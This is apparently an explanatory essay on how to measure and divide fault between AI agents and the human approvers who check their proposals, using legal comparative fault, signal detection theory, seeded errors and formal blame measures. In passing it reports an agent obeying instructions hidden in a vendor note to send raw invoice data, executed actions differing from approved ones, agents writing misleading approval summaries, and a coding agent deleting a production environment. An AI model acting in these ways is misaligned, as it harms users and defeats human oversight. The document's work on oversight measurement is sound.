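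Seven weeks later, the U.S. Supreme Court made a similar change for ships in *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co.* (1975). A tanker had run aground outside New York Harbor on a windy night when a breakwater light maintained by the Coast Guard was out. The trial court put 25% of the fault on the Coast Guard and 75% on the ship, whose captain had set a new course without using radar or a chart to check his position. The court still had to split the damages equally, as admiralty law had required since 1855. The Supreme Court ruled that damages should be divided in proportion to fault, and kept the equal split only for cases where the faults are equal or cannot be fairly measured.

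That exception is a reasonable guide to when a fixed split makes sense for approvals. Charging half the error to the agent and half to the human is defensible when a company has only one incident and its log lacks the detail to reconstruct it, but a company with 1,000 proposals can usually measure a better split.

Proportional fault can also be hard to apply. The Supreme Court of California conceded that setting percentages can be perplexing when the facts are hard, and that jurors may be tempted to average their guesses. It also noted that comparing fault is harder when some of the responsible parties are not in court. Approvals have a similar problem, since the person who designed the approval prompt or decided how many prompts to send seldom appears in the log.

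The legal analogy fails in two respects. First, damages are a fixed sum that somebody has to bear, so the shares must add up to the whole, but the errors on two performance records don't have to add up to anything. Second, courts consider only accidents. If the captain had made the same blind turn and missed the sandbar, no judge would have heard of it, but a record of his reliability should include it. Similarly, any method of computing shares of escaped errors leaves out the bad proposals that an approver caught.

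### Keeping two records

Under the two-record rule, the company scores the agent only on *p*, the rate of bad proposals among all it makes, including the rejected ones. It scores the approver only on *d*, the catch rate, and *f*, the false rejection rate. The agent then has 50 bad proposals per 1,000 in both offices, and the weak checker has a catch rate of 13.6% with either agent. The company can still publish *p*(1−*d*), the rate of errors that reach customers, as a result for the pair without charging it to either.

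The rule takes more work to apply than the others because somebody has to judge the rejected proposals. Counting every rejection as an agent error would include good proposals that the approver wrongly rejected. Companies can avoid judging every rejection by having a second person review a sample, or by inserting deliberate errors.

The approver's record needs both rates because a change in either one alone is ambiguous. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee other models' work, uses signal detection theory to separate two things that affect them. Sensitivity is how well the overseer distinguishes flawed work from sound work. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before rejecting. In the standard formulas, with *z* as the inverse of the normal distribution,

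sensitivity = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*)

criterion = −½[*z*(*d*) + *z*(*f*)]

and a lower criterion means a greater readiness to reject.

The formulas help interpret the display experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, where the consequence display raised both *d* and *f*. Sensitivity was about 1.26 with the conventional prompt and 1.77 with the consequence display, while the criterion fell from 0.75 to 0.19. So approvers who saw the consequence display distinguished bad requests from good ones more accurately and were also more inclined to reject requests in general, two effects that a catch rate alone would not separate.

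*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code, gives companies reason not to score approvers on measures such as time spent or checks performed, even if these are easier to collect. Participants tested the code and looked at its results, but in ways that could not reveal the hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. The paper concludes that neither activity, confidence nor the correctness of the final result is enough on its own to show whether someone is really overseeing an agent.

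Keeping two records removes the other party's rate from the arithmetic, but the parties can still influence each other. Because rare errors can lower vigilance, *d* could fall after the company buys the better agent. *Beyond Accuracy* argues that an agent's detailed account of its work can also move an overseer's criterion, because it contains more claims that the overseer may try and fail to confirm. The fairest comparisons are therefore between approvers who check similar agents through the same display, and between agents that do the same kind of work.

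### When the display hid the danger

Suppose the email contains another customer's data, but the approval prompt shows only the recipient and the subject line. The proposal is bad and counts against the agent as usual. Counting it as a miss for the approver would be accurate as a forecast, since the next such email will probably get through too, but it would be misleading about the approver, who was not shown the data.

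*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, offers a useful distinction here. It asks whether the cues to a problem were accessible and timely, and separately whether the overseer could notice them. A company can divide the catch rate along the same line:

*d* = (share of bad proposals whose danger was visible) × (catch rate among those)

The formula assumes that nobody rejects a hidden danger by luck. Suppose that in the office with the weak checker, the danger was visible in only 20 of the 50 bad proposals. The approver's 6.8 catches would then be 34% of the 20 that anyone could have caught. Of the 43.2 errors that got through, 30 would be due to the display and 13.2 to the approver. This example is hypothetical. In the Anthropic study that supplied the 13.6% catch rate, the dangerous command was on the screen.

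Someone has to decide which dangers the approver could have seen, and hindsight makes almost all of them look visible. One possible test is to show the same screen to several other reviewers who have plenty of time and don't know the outcome. If none of them objects, the display is more likely at fault than the approver. If the agent wrote a misleading summary for the approval prompt, the fault goes on the agent's record, though a designer who lets an agent describe its own actions shares some of the fault.

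### Edited proposals

Many interfaces let the approver edit a proposal before allowing it, but the agent's record should depend on the original version. If the agent addressed an email to the wrong customer and the approver corrected the address, that counts as a bad proposal by the agent and a catch by the approver, even though the log may record an approval. If the approver only rewrote the greeting and left the wrong address, it counts as a bad proposal by the agent and a miss by the approver.

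If the agent's email was fine and the approver attached the wrong file, the approver introduced the error, and the company should count it separately. It should affect neither *d* nor *f*, because the proposal had no error for the approver to catch. To identify such cases, the company has to save both the email the agent proposed and the one the approver sent.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work on "approval laundering", in which the executed action differs from the one the user approved. This error is charged to the agent or to the software that runs it, because the approver had no part in it. The paper's own system prevents such errors by tying each approval to the exact details the person reviewed and checking again if they change.

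### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

The same paper gives an example in which every step looks acceptable. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would violate the user's instruction to share only the totals.

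A company has to judge each request together with its history, because no request here looks bad in isolation. It has to count the final request once as a bad proposal by the agent. Whether the approver also gets a miss depends on whether the prompt displayed that history. The researchers' automated monitor detected 69 of 80 such violations when it tracked earlier events, but only 16 of 80 when it didn't. A person who sees only the last step presumably does no better. But a lack of history can't excuse every miss, because people who had the full history in a chronological log still approved 29 of 80 such requests, and those who saw the consequence display approved 22 of 80.

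Some harms appear only across many cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loan-servicing agent that proposes reminders, restructured loans, collections and account freezes. The agent has no field for gender, but its proposals for collection could still fall more heavily on women. A reviewer could then approve each of them on good grounds and never see the pattern. Only someone who reviews the totals could catch it, and the company has to assign somebody to do that.

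### More prompts than anyone could read

The reviewer in the loan example receives about three hundred proposals a day, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* raises the question of whether that person is responsible for all of them. In an eight-hour day with no breaks or other work, the reviewer would have 96 seconds for each proposal, which may be enough to check a reminder letter but is hardly enough to check a decision to freeze someone's account.

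According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, a duty assigned to someone should be achievable with their abilities and the support available, and it should not conflict with their other duties. By that standard, someone who tells a reviewer to read three hundred files carefully and also clear the queue by five o'clock has assigned the duty badly and is at fault for some of the errors the reviewer approves.

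It is hard to say how many approved errors to charge to an overload of prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which would raise the escaped errors per 50 bad proposals from 41.5 to 47.5. If the number of prompts caused the whole decline, the company could charge the extra 6 to whoever set the volume. But the other 41.5 would have escaped anyway, so overload explains only a small part of the misses in that study. It might explain more for approvers who start the day with a high catch rate, since their rate can drop more.

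### When to keep a third record

A third record, for the interface or the organisation, is worth keeping when some errors would continue even if the company replaced both the agent and the approver with equally good ones. Errors caused by hidden dangers, missing history or impossible workloads are of this kind. *The Integrator Advantage* warns that without proper support a human approver is "formally responsible but practically powerless", and should not become a liability buffer for a poorly designed system. Mitchell and colleagues complain that oversight should be a joint effort of developers, deployers and users but falls almost entirely on users. Their division suggests splitting the third record between developer and deployer, since the developer usually controls the display and the deployer controls the workload.

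Accident investigators already work in roughly this way, faulting a company without excusing the operator. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, named the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. The contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency.

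An organisation's record can also matter when people disagree about what the agent did. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused an outage in December 2025 by deciding to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was user error, in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool could have led to the same result. Neither account mentions anyone approving the deletion, so there may have been no approver to charge. Even on Amazon's version, the access settings allowed the damage, and one of the company's remedies was mandatory peer review for production access. Amazon said of a separate incident involving AI tools that its systems had let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have. In both cases, Amazon described faults that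 could go on the organisation's record, separate from those of the agent and the approver.

The danger of keeping a third record, for the organisation's errors, is that an investigator who tries hard enough can blame almost any miss on the screen, the workload or the training, and so always leave the approver's record clean. The company should therefore decide in advance what a prompt must display and how many prompts a person can handle, and charge the organisation only when it failed to meet those standards.

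### The objection from blameless review

Many engineers would object to keeping fault records on people. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company reviews outages, recommends blameless reports that identify the contributing causes without accusing any person or team. It argues that "you can't 'fix' people, but you can fix systems and processes", and that people who expect finger-pointing will hide problems for fear of punishment, so the organisation will stop learning about them.

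Evidence from other fields supports the worry. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on incident reporting, found that many nurses feared discipline, demotion or losing their jobs if they filed a report. Moxon reported for FlightGlobal that incident reports from Dutch air traffic controllers fell by 50% after prosecutors brought a case over a near-collision at Schiphol airport in 1998. The court found the three controllers partly to blame but did not punish them, so the prosecution alone seems to have deterred reporting.

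A company can keep a reliability statistic without punishing anyone. Denmark passed a similar law for aviation in 2001. It required staff to report safety occurrences but barred the authorities from disclosing the reports or using them to prosecute people. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), reports of operational occurrences rose by more than 75%. Immunity may not have been the only cause, because reporting became compulsory and confidential at the same time. Confidentiality probably mattered a good deal. Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007) recalled that after a freedom of information law forced it to reveal the contents of reports in 1997, the number it received fell to half the 1996 level.

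Google's own practice is also compatible with keeping records. The chapter says that a postmortem clearly identifies the actions that led to an incident, and it describes an engineer who took down a critical service for four minutes, quickly reversed the change, and received two bonuses and a round of applause. Blameless review rules out concluding from a bad outcome that the person is bad. For a single miss, assuming that the approver acted sensibly on the information available is a good way to find faults in the display. But over hundreds of proposals, two approvers with the same display and workload may have different catch rates, and a company that refuses to measure this can't help the one who needs it.

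The reply holds only if the statistic carries no penalties. Once a manager uses catch rates to set pay, approvers have a reason to keep quiet about errors they missed. The software logs their clicks automatically, but an approver is often the first to learn that an approved email went to the wrong person. If half of the 43.2 escaped errors in the weak office went unreported, the agent would appear to have made 28.4 bad proposals instead of 50, and the approver's catch rate would appear to be 24% instead of 13.6%. Punishing approvers for their misses could make both records look better without reducing the number of customers harmed.

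## Separating the agent's error rate from the approver's catch rate

Keeping two records requires separate figures for the agent's bad-proposal rate, *p*, and the approver's catch rate, *d*. The rate of escaped errors isn't enough to calculate either figure, because it equals *p*(1−*d*) and many pairs of values give the same product. The weak checker in the running example (*p* = 5%, *d* = 13.6%) lets through about 4.3 errors per 100 proposals. A strong checker (*d* = 89%) lets through about as many if the agent makes bad proposals 39.3% of the time, nearly eight times as often as the first agent.

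Counting rejections as well would settle the matter if approvers never rejected good proposals. They do, so two very different offices can still produce the same log:

| Per 1,000 proposals | Better agent, weak and fussy checker | Worse agent, strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 50 | 393 |
| Caught errors | 6.8 | 349.8 |
| False rejections | 343 | 0 |
| **Rejections in the log** | **349.8** | **349.8** |
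| **Escaped errors** | **43.2** | **43.2** |

The log contains two numbers, but the company needs to find three unknowns (*p*, *d* and the false-rejection rate, *f*). It has to measure one of them some other way and can then calculate the other two. If it knows *d*, for example, it can divide the rate of escaped errors by 1−*d* to get *p*. This assumes that somebody notices every escaped error. If people notice only half, the calculated *p* will be half the true value.

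The log sets limits on *p* even without extra measurement. *p* is lowest if every rejected proposal was good and highest if every one was bad, so it lies between the escaped-error rate and that rate plus the rejection rate. For the log in the table, the range is 4.3% to 39.3%. For the weak checker in the running example, who rejects only 6.8 proposals per 1,000, it is 4.3% to 5%. An approver who rejects few proposals makes the range narrower but lets more of the agent's errors reach customers.

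### Outcomes that only approval reveals

Rejected proposals lack outcomes, which is an example of the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues studied this problem in bail decisions, where only released defendants can fail to appear in court (*The Selective Labels Problem*, 2017).

A method called contraction relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge and removes those that a predictive model rates as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares the failure rate among the remaining defendants with the rate among those the stricter judge released. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases.

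A company can use the same difference between approvers if it assigns proposals to them at random. Suppose the weak and strong checkers share one agent's proposals. We can infer from the weak checker's log that *p* is between 4.32% and 5%. Since the strong checker faces the same *p* and lets through 0.55%, their *d* must be between 87% and 89%. Assignment must be random because *p* would differ between the two checkers if a manager sent the difficult cases to the better one.

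*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another approach, which counts a case as bad if several decision-makers consistently reject it. For agents, this would wrongly count a harmless command as bad if it looked alarming to everyone.

With a single approver, the company needs stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* obtains exact estimates only if two conditions hold. Acceptance must be unrelated to the outcome among cases that look alike in the log, and every kind of case must have some chance of acceptance. If the approver knows something the log omits, the first condition fails, and the paper gives only ranges for a particular choice of losses.

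Measuring whether a change helps the approver is easier than measuring the approver's total error rate. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether arrestees had to post cash bail. The judge saw a risk-assessment tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen group of cases. Because randomisation made the two groups of cases alike on average, the researchers could estimate the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the recommendation, even though they could not measure either rate.

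The same reasoning applies to approvals. Suppose a company shows 1,000 randomly chosen proposals in a plain prompt and another 1,000 with a warning added. The agent carries out 43 harmful actions and 900 harmless ones with the plain prompt, and 20 harmful and 880 harmless ones with the warning. Both groups should contain about the same number of good proposals, so 20 fewer harmless actions mean about 20 more false rejections. The warning therefore prevented about 23 harms and caused about 20 false rejections, and the company can weigh one against the other without knowing *p*, *d* or *f*.

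In Dane County, the judge agreed with the tool about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but did not make fewer errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that one case does not affect the next, and they used only first arrests to make this more credible. The assumption could easily fail for approvers, since someone who gets used to warnings may relax when a prompt has none. Randomising by day instead of by prompt would reduce that problem.

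A company may also want to know how an automated checker would do without the human, but past data can only partly show this. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from experience with a microlender. Repayment data showed who was right when a loan officer granted a loan that the AI would have refused, but there was no repayment to examine when an officer refused a loan that the AI would have granted. Similarly, a company can run a new classifier on last year's proposals, but it can't score the ones that a person rejected and the classifier would allow.

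In 9.4% of the cases that the judge decided without seeing the tool's recommendation, the judge imposed cash bail and the tool would have recommended release without a deposit. If both kinds of error count equally, the uncertainty about the difference in error rates is twice that share, so the cases decided without the recommendation would by themselves leave a range 18.8 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining them with the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, and found that the tool alone did worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

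### Inserting known errors

A company can measure *d* directly with seeded errors. It collects bad proposals like those its agent makes, inserts them at random among the real ones, and prevents them from taking effect even if the approver accepts them. The share that the approver rejects is the estimate of *d*. Hsu and colleagues suggest that financial institutions periodically test approvers with harmless but materially wrong proposals. If the approvers consistently accept by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would move the agent from tier T2 to T3, which is for agents that handle a whole task and ask for help only when needed.

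Once the company knows *d*, it can calculate *p* by dividing the escaped errors by 1 − *d*. In the weak office, 43.2 escaped errors divided by 0.864 gives 50 bad proposals per 1,000. When the approver is good, a small error in *d* can greatly change the result. In the strong office, 5.5 escaped errors and a *d* of 89% also give 50, but if slightly easy seeds raised the estimate of *d* to 95%, the same 5.5 errors would give 110.

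Airports have used seeded errors for years. A system called threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test if they fall below a minimum hit rate.

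The inserted images don't always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from one European airport, where the average hit rate was 88%. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, either because the threat was badly placed or because no terrorist would hide it there (for example, a gun on top of a small purse). This was true of 65% of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag. Since unrealistic images should be easier to spot, the researchers concluded that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats.

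Recognising seeds could greatly inflate an approver's measured catch rate. If someone with a true catch rate of 13.6% recognised a third of the seeds as fakes and rejected all of those, their measured rate would be about 42%. A company can reduce this risk by building seeds from its agent's own past mistakes. Seeds may still rank approvers correctly when the measured rates are wrong, as they seem to at airports, where screeners who do better on projected threats also do better on a certification test, but calculating *p* requires the true catch rate.

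Frequent seeds also change the behaviour they measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find rare letters among similar ones and added "probe" trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, the probes raised the share of trials with a target from 20% to 40%, and participants found 75.6% of the targets in ordinary trials, up from 68.0%. In another, probes did not help participants find a target that never appeared in them. Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to participants sensing that targets were more common, rather than to the feedback after each probe.

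Adding 10 seeds to 1,000 of the office agent's proposals would raise the share of bad ones only from 5% to 5.9%, and adding 200 would raise it to 20.8%. Adding 200 might make the approver more alert, which is good for customers, but the measured *d* would then apply only while the company kept seeding at that rate. If all the seeds were dangerous shell commands, the approver might also get better at spotting those but not wrong email addresses.

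People probably catch more threats when they know they are looking for them than they do at work. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a game with 40,000 plays, in which players caught about two-thirds of the threats. Testers in Anthropic's study, who did not know what it was measuring, caught 13.6%. The game and the study also used different commands, and the game's author concedes that several prompts were ambiguous because they lacked context.

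### Reviewing a sample again

A second reviewer can estimate *p* by judging a random sample of all proposals, including rejected ones, because a sample of only approved proposals would miss the errors the approver caught. The company hides the approver's decisions from the reviewer and provides the context that was available at the time. If the reviewer finds 20 bad proposals in a sample of 400, the estimate of *p* is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%. Comparing the reviewer's judgements with the approver's decisions also gives estimates of *d* and *f*.

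The second reviewer makes mistakes as well. Suppose that person catches 60% of bad proposals and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. Per 1,000 proposals, the reviewer would flag 30 bad ones and 19 good ones, for an apparent *p* of 4.9%. The total is almost right by luck, but more than a third of the flagged proposals are fine, and using them to score the approver would produce a wrong *d*. If seeded tests have measured the reviewer's own rates, *d*₂ and *f*₂, the company can correct the total:

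*p* = (share flagged − *f*₂) / (*d*₂ − *f*₂)

The correction fixes the total but does not identify which flags were wrong. Giving the reviewer more time and information would help identify them.

A language model is an inexpensive second reviewer, but its verdicts can be consistent and still wrong. Im (2026) tested this on 2,160 simulated customer-service episodes in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. A model acting as judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's answers in only 56.2% of episodes. It passed at least 10 of the 11 episodes in which the agent changed a database against policy. A stronger judge passed 6. When Im gave the stronger judge the policy document, it failed all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes.

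A simple rule that compared whether a change was expected with whether one occurred also caught all 11. The rule relied on the benchmark to specify whether a change was expected, information a working office would not have. To set a human standard, Im had two people independently label 120 episodes, with separate scores for the task, compliance with policy and the decision to change data. A company could also score these separately, since an agent may complete a customer's request perfectly without having permission to do it.

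### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Two reviewers who examine the same proposals independently can provide an estimate of how many bad ones neither found. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 bad proposals, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. A found 10 of B's 15, which suggests that A catches two-thirds of bad proposals. If A's 20 are two-thirds of the total, there are 30. Together the reviewers found 25, so they missed about 5. In general,

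estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) / finds in common

The original approver can serve as A, provided that somebody first removes the false rejections from the list.

The formula requires that B be no more likely to find a proposal because A found it. This can be checked in Anthropic's experiment, where the number of dangerous commands is known. The testers caught 143 and the classifier caught 937, with 137 in common. The formula gives 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands, but there were 1,053. Together the testers and classifier caught 943, so the formula implies that 35 were missed by both, when the actual number was 110.

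The estimate is too low because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Two human reviewers who read the same misleading summary would probably share even more of their misses. If one reviewer looked for privacy problems and the other for accounting mistakes, they would find few of the same errors, and the estimated total would be too high. It is safer to treat the result as a rough warning that errors remain than as a measurement of *p*.

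### Running rejected proposals in a sandbox

A company could also find out what rejected actions would have done by running them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where they can't affect anything real. It would set the copy to the system's state at the time of the proposal, run the action, and compare the files or database before and after. In the log with 350 rejections, this would distinguish the two offices, since about 7 of the rejected actions would do harm in one and all 350 in the other. Adding the harmful rejections to the escaped errors gives the agent's total errors, and so *p*, while the share of those errors that the approver rejected gives *d*.

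Sandboxing works best for actions whose harm is visible inside the computer, such as deleting a table. It works badly for the office agent's emails, because a sandbox can show which message would go out but not whether the recipient was entitled to read it. It can also mislead when an action depends on an outside service. A payment the approver rejected might fail in the sandbox only because the bank's server is missing, and a careless analyst would then count it as harmless. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

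### Careful approvers and indiscriminate ones

An approver who rejects everything would get a perfect score on seeded errors. The company therefore needs *f* as well, from known good proposals mixed in with the seeds or from a second review. The sensitivity and criterion formulas from signal detection theory then separate the ability to tell good proposals from bad ones from a general readiness to reject:

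| Hypothetical approver | *d* | *f* | Sensitivity | Criterion | Rejections per 1,000 proposals (*p* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 140, of which 45 bad |
| Rejects 90% at random | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 | 900, of which 45 bad |
| Rejects 3% at random | 3% | 3% | 0 | 1.88 | 30, of which 1.5 bad |

The first two approvers catch the same number of errors, but the second also stops 855 good proposals. The formulas fail for an approver who rejects everything, because the normal distribution has no finite value for 100%. Analysts usually correct for this by adding 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases, for both seeds and good proposals. An approver who rejects all 20 seeds and all 20 good proposals then has a *d* and an *f* of 97.6%, and a sensitivity of zero.

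*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes how airport researchers use the same classification, but at an airport a rejected bag only goes for a second search. In an office, the right criterion depends on how much harm a false rejection does. An approver of large payments should reject more readily than an approver of reminder letters, so a low criterion is not in itself a fault.

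Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a related distinction for people who form their own view before seeing the AI's advice. They measure how often the person follows the AI when the person and the AI disagree. They then compare the person's score with the best score an ideal decision-maker could get from the available information, and with the best score that decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.

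Suppose there are 100 disagreements, of which the AI is right in 60 and the person in 40, and that the available information is enough to tell which is which. Always following the AI scores 60 and the ideal decision-maker scores 100, so good judgement could add 40 points. The person follows the AI 70 times and is right in 45 of those cases and 15 of the other 30, for a score of 60. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 70 times would score 90. Following the AI too often therefore loses 10 points, or 25% of the possible gain. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The other 30 points, or 75%, are discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

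Researchers who ran an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Applying the method to that experiment showed that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. If approvers have the same problem, telling them to reject more often won't help much, and they need information that helps them tell correct proposals from incorrect ones.

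The method is hard to apply to approvals because it requires the correct answer for every case and the approver's own choice before seeing the agent's, and few approvers record that choice. A company could collect both for a small sample by asking approvers to choose a recipient or an amount before it shows them the proposal. The ideal score is also hard to estimate when every case is different, because a calculation that treats each case as fully predictable will set the standard too high.

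### What approval times, edits and rejections can show

Hsu and colleagues list approval times, edit rates and rejection rates among the signs that an approver is really checking. These are very easy to collect, but they show much more reliably that an approver isn't reading than that one is.

A run of two-second approvals on long emails is good evidence of rubber-stamping, because two seconds is too short to read them. A two-minute approval may mean that the approver read carefully or that they were away from the screen. Edits show that somebody looked at the text, but a careful approver will have little to edit if the agent is very good. Rejection rates are as ambiguous as Claude Code's 97% approval rate, and they should fall when the agent improves.

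A company can test these indicators against seeded errors. If approvers who take longer also catch more seeded errors, approval time is a useful indicator in that office, and a sudden drop in it would be a reason to seed more errors. Without this check, the company can use the indicators to help decide whom to test, but should not put them on anyone's record in place of *d*.

### How many cases are enough

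The 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment comes from 1,053 trials and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11.6% to 15.8%. Few companies could run that many trials on one approver. An approver who catches 3 of 20 seeded errors has a measured rate of 15%, but the interval runs from about 5% to 36%, so the company could not tell a poor approver from a mediocre one.

Measuring a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 seeded errors, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 384. At one seeded error per 100 proposals, 96 of them require about 9,600 proposals, which is 32 working days for a reviewer who handles 300 a day and most of a year for one who handles 40. Seeding errors more often would shorten the wait but make the approver more alert than usual. Small offices will probably have to combine results from several approvers and accept a catch rate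 for the group instead of for each person.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If *n* independent actions produce no failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This bound is the failure rate *q* that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time, and solving (1−*q*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*. The bound is 3% after 100 clean actions and 0.1% after 3,000. The calculation assumes that somebody would notice a failure and that conditions stay the same, so a new model version should restart the count.

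For an agent with an approver, the bound applies to the rate of escaped errors, *p*(1−*d*), not to the agent's error rate, *p*. Suppose two offices each go 1,000 proposals without an escaped error, so that *p*(1−*d*) is probably below 0.3% in both. Then *p* is below about 0.35% in the office with the weak checker, but it could be as high as 2.7% in the office with the strong checker, because that checker would have stopped most of the bad proposals.

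## Dividing blame by causal contribution and by information

A company that has measured *p* and *d* can calculate how much each party contributed to the 43.2 escaped errors in the office with the weak checker, instead of fixing a split in advance. Philosophers, computer scientists and engineers have proposed several methods, and their answers differ widely. Much of the difference comes from the baseline each method compares with the approver's actual behaviour.

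### Proposal and approval as causes

The usual starting point is the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If an agent proposes a harmful email and a human approves it, the proposal and the approval are both causes, because the email would not have been sent without either one. The test does not divide causation into shares, and it also counts many other events as causes, such as the manager's decision to buy the agent.

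Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, express such tests with structural equations, which state how each variable depends on the others. For the office, let *B* be 1 if the proposal is bad and *A* be 1 if the person approves it. Then

harm = *B* × *A*

We test whether the approval caused the harm by setting *A* to 0, leaving *B* at 1 and recalculating. The harm disappears, so the approval was a cause. It also disappears if we set *B* to 0 and leave *A* at 1, so the proposal was a cause too.

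The but-for test fails when something else would have caused the same harm. Suppose that if the first approver had rejected the email, the agent would have sent it to a second approver, who would have said yes. The email would have gone out either way, so under the but-for test the first approval was not a cause. Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation avoids this by changing the first approver's answer while holding fixed the fact that the second approver never approved anything. The email then stays unsent, so the first approval counts as a cause. Lawyers have a similar solution, the NESS test, which counts an event as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the NESS test with the Halpern-Pearl definition.

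Chockler and Halpern then make responsibility a matter of degree. They count *k*, the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the harm depended on the event in question, and set the degree of responsibility at 1/(*k*+1). If a candidate wins an election 6–5, switching any one of the winner's votes would change the result, so each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people must switch before the result depends on any one of the remaining votes, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

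With one agent and one approver, *k* is 0 for both and each has a degree of 1, so both count as fully responsible. The measure becomes useful only when a company has several approvers. If two people review each email and either can block it, both have a degree of 1 for approving a bad one. If one yes is enough to send the email and both say yes, each has a degree of 1/2, while the agent still has 1. If ten reviewers all said yes under that rule, each would have 1/10, so a company could make reviewers who approve everything without checking look less responsible by hiring more of them.

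### What the approver could have known

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern add a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

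An approver who clicks yes without reading is in a similar position. If 5% of proposals are bad, each blind click has a degree of blame of 0.05, whether or not harm follows. Over 1,000 proposals, the blame adds up to 50, which is the number of harms that blind approval would let through. A list of incidents would give the same total, but it would count only the approvals that led to harm instead of every careless one. With the better agent, which makes 5 bad proposals per 1,000, the total blame for blind approval is only 5.

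Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also ask what else the person could have done and what it would have cost. They start with δ, the amount by which the chosen action raised the probability of harm compared with an alternative, and set it to zero if the alternative was no safer. They then reduce it for cost:

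degree of blameworthiness = δ × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

The number *N* must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. If the alternative costs no more than the chosen action, cost does not reduce the figure for that alternative. The person's blameworthiness is the highest figure that any alternative gives. The cost term covers cases like Bob's, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Few people would blame Bob, although his inaction made Tom's death certain.

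Assigning blame for approvals also requires the cost term, because an approver can always prevent harm by rejecting everything. Suppose the weak checker needs two extra minutes per proposal to check as well as the strong checker, and each good proposal rejected wastes 30 minutes of work. Rejecting everything then wastes an average of 28.5 minutes per proposal.

| Alternative for the weak checker | Fall in the chance of harm (δ) | Extra cost | Blameworthiness, *N* = 30 | Blameworthiness, *N* = 300 |
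|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check as well as the strong checker | 3.77 points | 2 minutes | 3.52 points | 3.74 points |
| Reject everything | 4.32 points | 28.5 minutes | 0.22 points | 3.91 points |

If *N*, which sets the weight of cost, is 30, the approver is at fault for not checking more carefully, but if it is 300, the approver is at fault for not rejecting everything, which is absurd. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that this weight is somewhat subjective, but in an approval system it can determine what the approver did wrong.

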